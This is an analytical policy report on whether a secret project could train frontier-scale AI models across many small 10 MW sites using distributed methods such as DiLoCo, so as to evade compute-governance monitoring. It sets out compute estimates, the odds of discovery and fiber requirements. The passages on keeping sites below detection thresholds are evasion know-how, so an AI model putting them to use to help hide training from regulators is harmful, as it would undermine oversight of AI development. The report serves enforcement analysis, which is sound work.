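*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. In six months, a 10 MW site could therefore do three times the computing used for GPT-4 and nearly as much as was used for GPT-5. Other models needed far more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations as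 100 times larger than Grok 4's, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or eight times what the 10 MW site could do in six months.

The table shows how long the 10 MW site would take to match the training compute of several models and to reach several legal limits. The last column shows how long Colossus 2 would take if the whole site were used for one run at the same 40 percent. Colossus 2 is estimated to have 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026.

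| Amount of training | Operations | 10 MW site | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 days | 28 minutes |
| Safety evaluations under the EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 5 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 months | 10 hours |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 months | 31 hours |
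| Reporting under California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 months | 2 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 10 days |
| Bans proposed by Miotti and by Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 years | 20 days |

These times could easily be off by a factor of two. If the site held ordinary H100s rather than newer chips, 10 MW would power only about half as many, and every time in its column would double. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the times. At the 30 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumes for 8-bit training, the site would perform 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months.

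The gap between the 10 MW site and the largest sites is much wider than that uncertainty. Colossus 2 uses about 160 times as much power as the 10 MW site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The 10 MW site would complete about half a run a month.

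Training for longer has diminishing value, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman uses an earlier formula for the longest run that makes sense:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

At recent growth rates, the limit is about 4.5 months. If a treaty slowed all three kinds of growth as much as Rahman assumes, the limit would rise to 740 days, long enough for the 10 MW site to perform half as many operations as training Grok 4 took. But searchers and potential informants would also have two years instead of six months to find or report the site.

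### What the figure for a single run leaves out

These times assume that every chip works on one run and that the run succeeds. Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to choose the data, the design and the settings. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, they usually add reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects much of the computing at very large clusters to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data instead of pretraining.

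In reinforcement learning, generating the trial answers can take most of the computing. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing. If a hidden project spent half its computing on experiments and a quarter on reinforcement learning, it would have 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations left for pretraining over six months, about three-quarters of GPT-4's total.

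The project also has to run the finished model. According to Rahman, what developers spend on this over a model's lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of what they spend on training. A secret project has no public to serve, so it could spend much less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. If the chips reach 10 percent of their peak, the site can produce 5 million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model to write 50 tokens per second each. The project would therefore probably have enough computing to use its model, though the chips couldn't train a successor at the same time.

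A project could avoid the expense of pretraining by starting from a published model, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The treaty draft in the first row of the table sets a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of existing models, which a 10 MW site would pass in seven hours.

### How separate sites can train one model

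A project that needs more computing power than one small site can provide could split the work among several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training by one developer across many sites, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training by many contributors who pool their computers. A secret project would normally be distributed, but most of the public evidence about training over slow connections comes from decentralised projects.

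Ordinary training combines results after every batch of data, which is far too slow over the internet for a large model. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data, trains alone for up to 500 steps, then sends out only the difference between its starting model and its current one. DiLoCo averages these differences to update the shared model, and every site continues from the new version. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step reduces the data sent by a factor of 500. Later versions round the numbers more coarsely, send only the largest changes at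 first, or transmit one part of the model while training continues on the rest.

Splitting a run wastes computing in two ways. The sites may have to wait for data, and faster links or better compression can nearly eliminate that loss. The other loss is harder to avoid. While the sites train separately, their copies drift apart, and an average of two good models can be worse than either. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight costs as much as reducing the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, it follows this rule:

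Penalty ≈ (number of sites)<sup>0.195</sup>

For 10,000 sites this gives a factor of 6, which matches Epoch AI's own rough extrapolation.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
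| Google DeepMind's test (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Successful training |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors | Internet | Close to a centralized run |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind in both computing and model size. Each participant contributed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results compressed by a factor of more than 146. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. The new model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data may account for much of the new model's result,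 so the comparison doesn't rule out that splitting the run hurt performance.

The run took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A single 10 MW site could do that in 33 hours.

*Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, which lasted 40 days and used mostly consumer graphics cards. The model was too large for many of these machines, so each one held only some of its layers. The run shows that machines too small to hold a model can still train it together, but it was even smaller than the Covenant-72B run.

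Google has published the most encouraging results for anyone who wants to split a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips continue without waiting for the others. With eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched ordinary training on benchmarks while using about 100 times less bandwidth. In one comparison, the average scores on text tests were 69.8 and 70.1. Such close scores don't rule out the penalty of 1.5, because a model trained with 1.5 times as much computing may score only slightly higher on a benchmark average.

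They also simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. The separate groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could adjust to lost chips. Google DeepMind (2026) reports also trying the method across real distances, in the 12-billion-parameter run in the table.

Epoch AI found that decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs had grown fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. A government that buys its own chips doesn't have that problem, so the forecast is a poor guide to what a government could do.

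### Dedicated fiber or an ordinary connection

Large companies can avoid most of the learning penalty by building links fast enough for ordinary training. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and processes a batch every five seconds. To slow the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites must exchange their results within a quarter of a second. A link of 6 petabits (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) per second is just fast enough:

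72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits per second ≈ 0.19 s

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fiber. Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

This is a design study, but companies are moving toward training across distant sites. Epoch AI mentions an NVIDIA test with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that its Fairwater sites form a network that supports a single training job, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart.

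Fiber on this scale is another sign of a large project. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Construction crews, landowners and permit offices learn of such routes, as they do of new power lines.

DiLoCo could remove the sign of dedicated fiber by sharing model updates less often. For a model with 400 billion parameters, each update is 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. If a training step takes five seconds, sharing an update after every step takes 1.3 terabits per second, which requires dedicated fiber. Sharing one every 500 steps takes an average of 2.6 gigabits per second, which many businesses can buy as an ordinary service. Rahman considers internet monitoring a weak defense for this reason, especially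 since most traffic is encrypted.

### The reference facility as 20 small sites

Splitting the 174 to 204 MW reference facility into 10 MW sites would produce about 17 to 20 sites. The staff figures in the table are based on the assumption that each small site keeps three people on duty at all hours, which takes about 15 employees per site.

| | One site | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Servers at each site | 12,500 | About 625 |
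| Air-cooled chillers at each site | About 126 | 6 or 7 |
| Power supply | New substation, often a new high-voltage line | 20 ordinary industrial connections |
| Buildings to lease or buy | One campus | 20 |
| Staff in total | About 150 | About 300 |
| Links that carry training data | Inside the campus | Between all the sites |

Each site is much less conspicuous than the original, but there are 20 landlords, 20 utility accounts and twice as many employees who might talk. Suppose that each site has a 5 percent chance of discovery during the project. If the chances are independent, the probability that searchers find at least one is:

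1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

Finding one site could lead to others through shared suppliers, staff or data links. But the sites' chances of being found may be linked, since a government that can hide one site can probably hide all 20, and in that case splitting the project across sites adds much less risk of discovery.

A shared rhythm in power use could also connect the sites. In a run like Covenant-72B's, the sites would pause together about every 21 minutes, which is slow enough for a utility that takes readings every minute to notice. Google's newer method has no common pause, so this clue would be weaker.

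The learning penalty makes the plan more expensive. By the rule above, training across 17 to 20 sites takes 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, so a 100-day run would take about 175 days. To finish in the original time, the project would need more sites, each of which raises the penalty slightly. The total would come to about 35 to 42 sites and 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, raising the cost from $5.5 billion to around $11 billion. At 40 sites, the chance of at least one discovery rises to 87 percent.

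Rahman's simulations estimate higher costs. With connections of 100 megabits per second and sites of no more than 16 H100s, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about three times as much as in one cluster, and the ratio is much higher for larger runs. Rahman still concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit while keeping each site below every proposed monitoring threshold. The results for the largest runs are speculative because the simulations extrapolate to as many as 250 times more copies than the underlying experiments used.

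A split project needs more chips than a single cluster for the same result, which is why Rahman favors chip registries, along with whistleblower programs and inspections. Scher and Thiergart also worry about combinations of sites with around 5,000 chips each. They suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of chips that inspectors already know about, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. These limits would not affect undeclared sites.

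### Less power for the same capability

The capability that fits under the 10 MW threshold is growing, partly because chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Rahman also cites chip performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.37 a year, which lowers a site's cost but doesn't make it harder to see.

Better algorithms have a larger effect. For pretraining, Rahman uses an improvement factor of 3 a year, so developers need a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months, or falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

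If both trends continue, the power needed for a fixed capability is divided each year by the product of the two improvement factors. The table starts from the reference facility's 189 MW. The treaty row uses Rahman's assumed improvements of 50 percent a year for software and 6 percent a year for hardware, with the hardware rate applied here to performance per watt.

| Yearly progress | Power falls each year by a factor of | Power after 3 years | Time until it fits in 10 MW |
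|---|---|---|---|
| Slow algorithms, newer chips | 2.9 | 7.9 MW | 2.8 years |
| Middle estimate, newer chips | 4.8 | 1.7 MW | 1.9 years |
| Fast algorithms, newer chips | 8.5 | 0.3 MW | 1.4 years |
| Middle estimate, same chips | 3 | 7.0 MW | 2.7 years |
| Strict treaty | 1.6 | 47 MW | 6.3 years |

Without a treaty, even under the slow estimate, a facility below the satellite threshold could match the reference facility's capability within three years. Centrifuges similarly reduced the power needed to enrich uranium, but this change is more gradual.

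The uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they write malware or design experiments. Some improvements may also help large runs more than small ones. And if the leading companies stop publishing their methods, a secret project would have to steal them or find its own.

### The leaders' sites grow too

An openly built project can use the same chips and algorithms as a hidden one, and can also keep adding power. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. A project that stays at 10 MW grows only 1.6 times a year, even if it replaces all its chips with the newest ones every year. Colossus 2 has about 150 times the computing capacity of the 10 MW site. If both trends held for three years, the largest site would have nearly 1,300 times as much as the 10 MW site.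 Better algorithms wouldn't close the gap, because they multiply what both sides can do.

If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, one in late 2026 would use around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 75 times what the 10 MW site can do in six months. The hidden project could plausibly reproduce a leading 2025 model, but it would fall further behind the leaders every year.

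If the searchers worry that a rival will secretly overtake everyone else, a hidden project that falls further behind is a smaller threat. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if much better models exist elsewhere. Those better models might help with defenses, if their owners deploy them in time.

The argument that leaders stay ahead also depends on their being free to keep growing. A treaty that caps large training runs would restrict the openly built sites, while a hidden project could keep improving its algorithms and might eventually overtake them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that a treaty's limit on computing has to fall as algorithms improve. They suggest studying whether bans on some research could slow that fall, because they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail.
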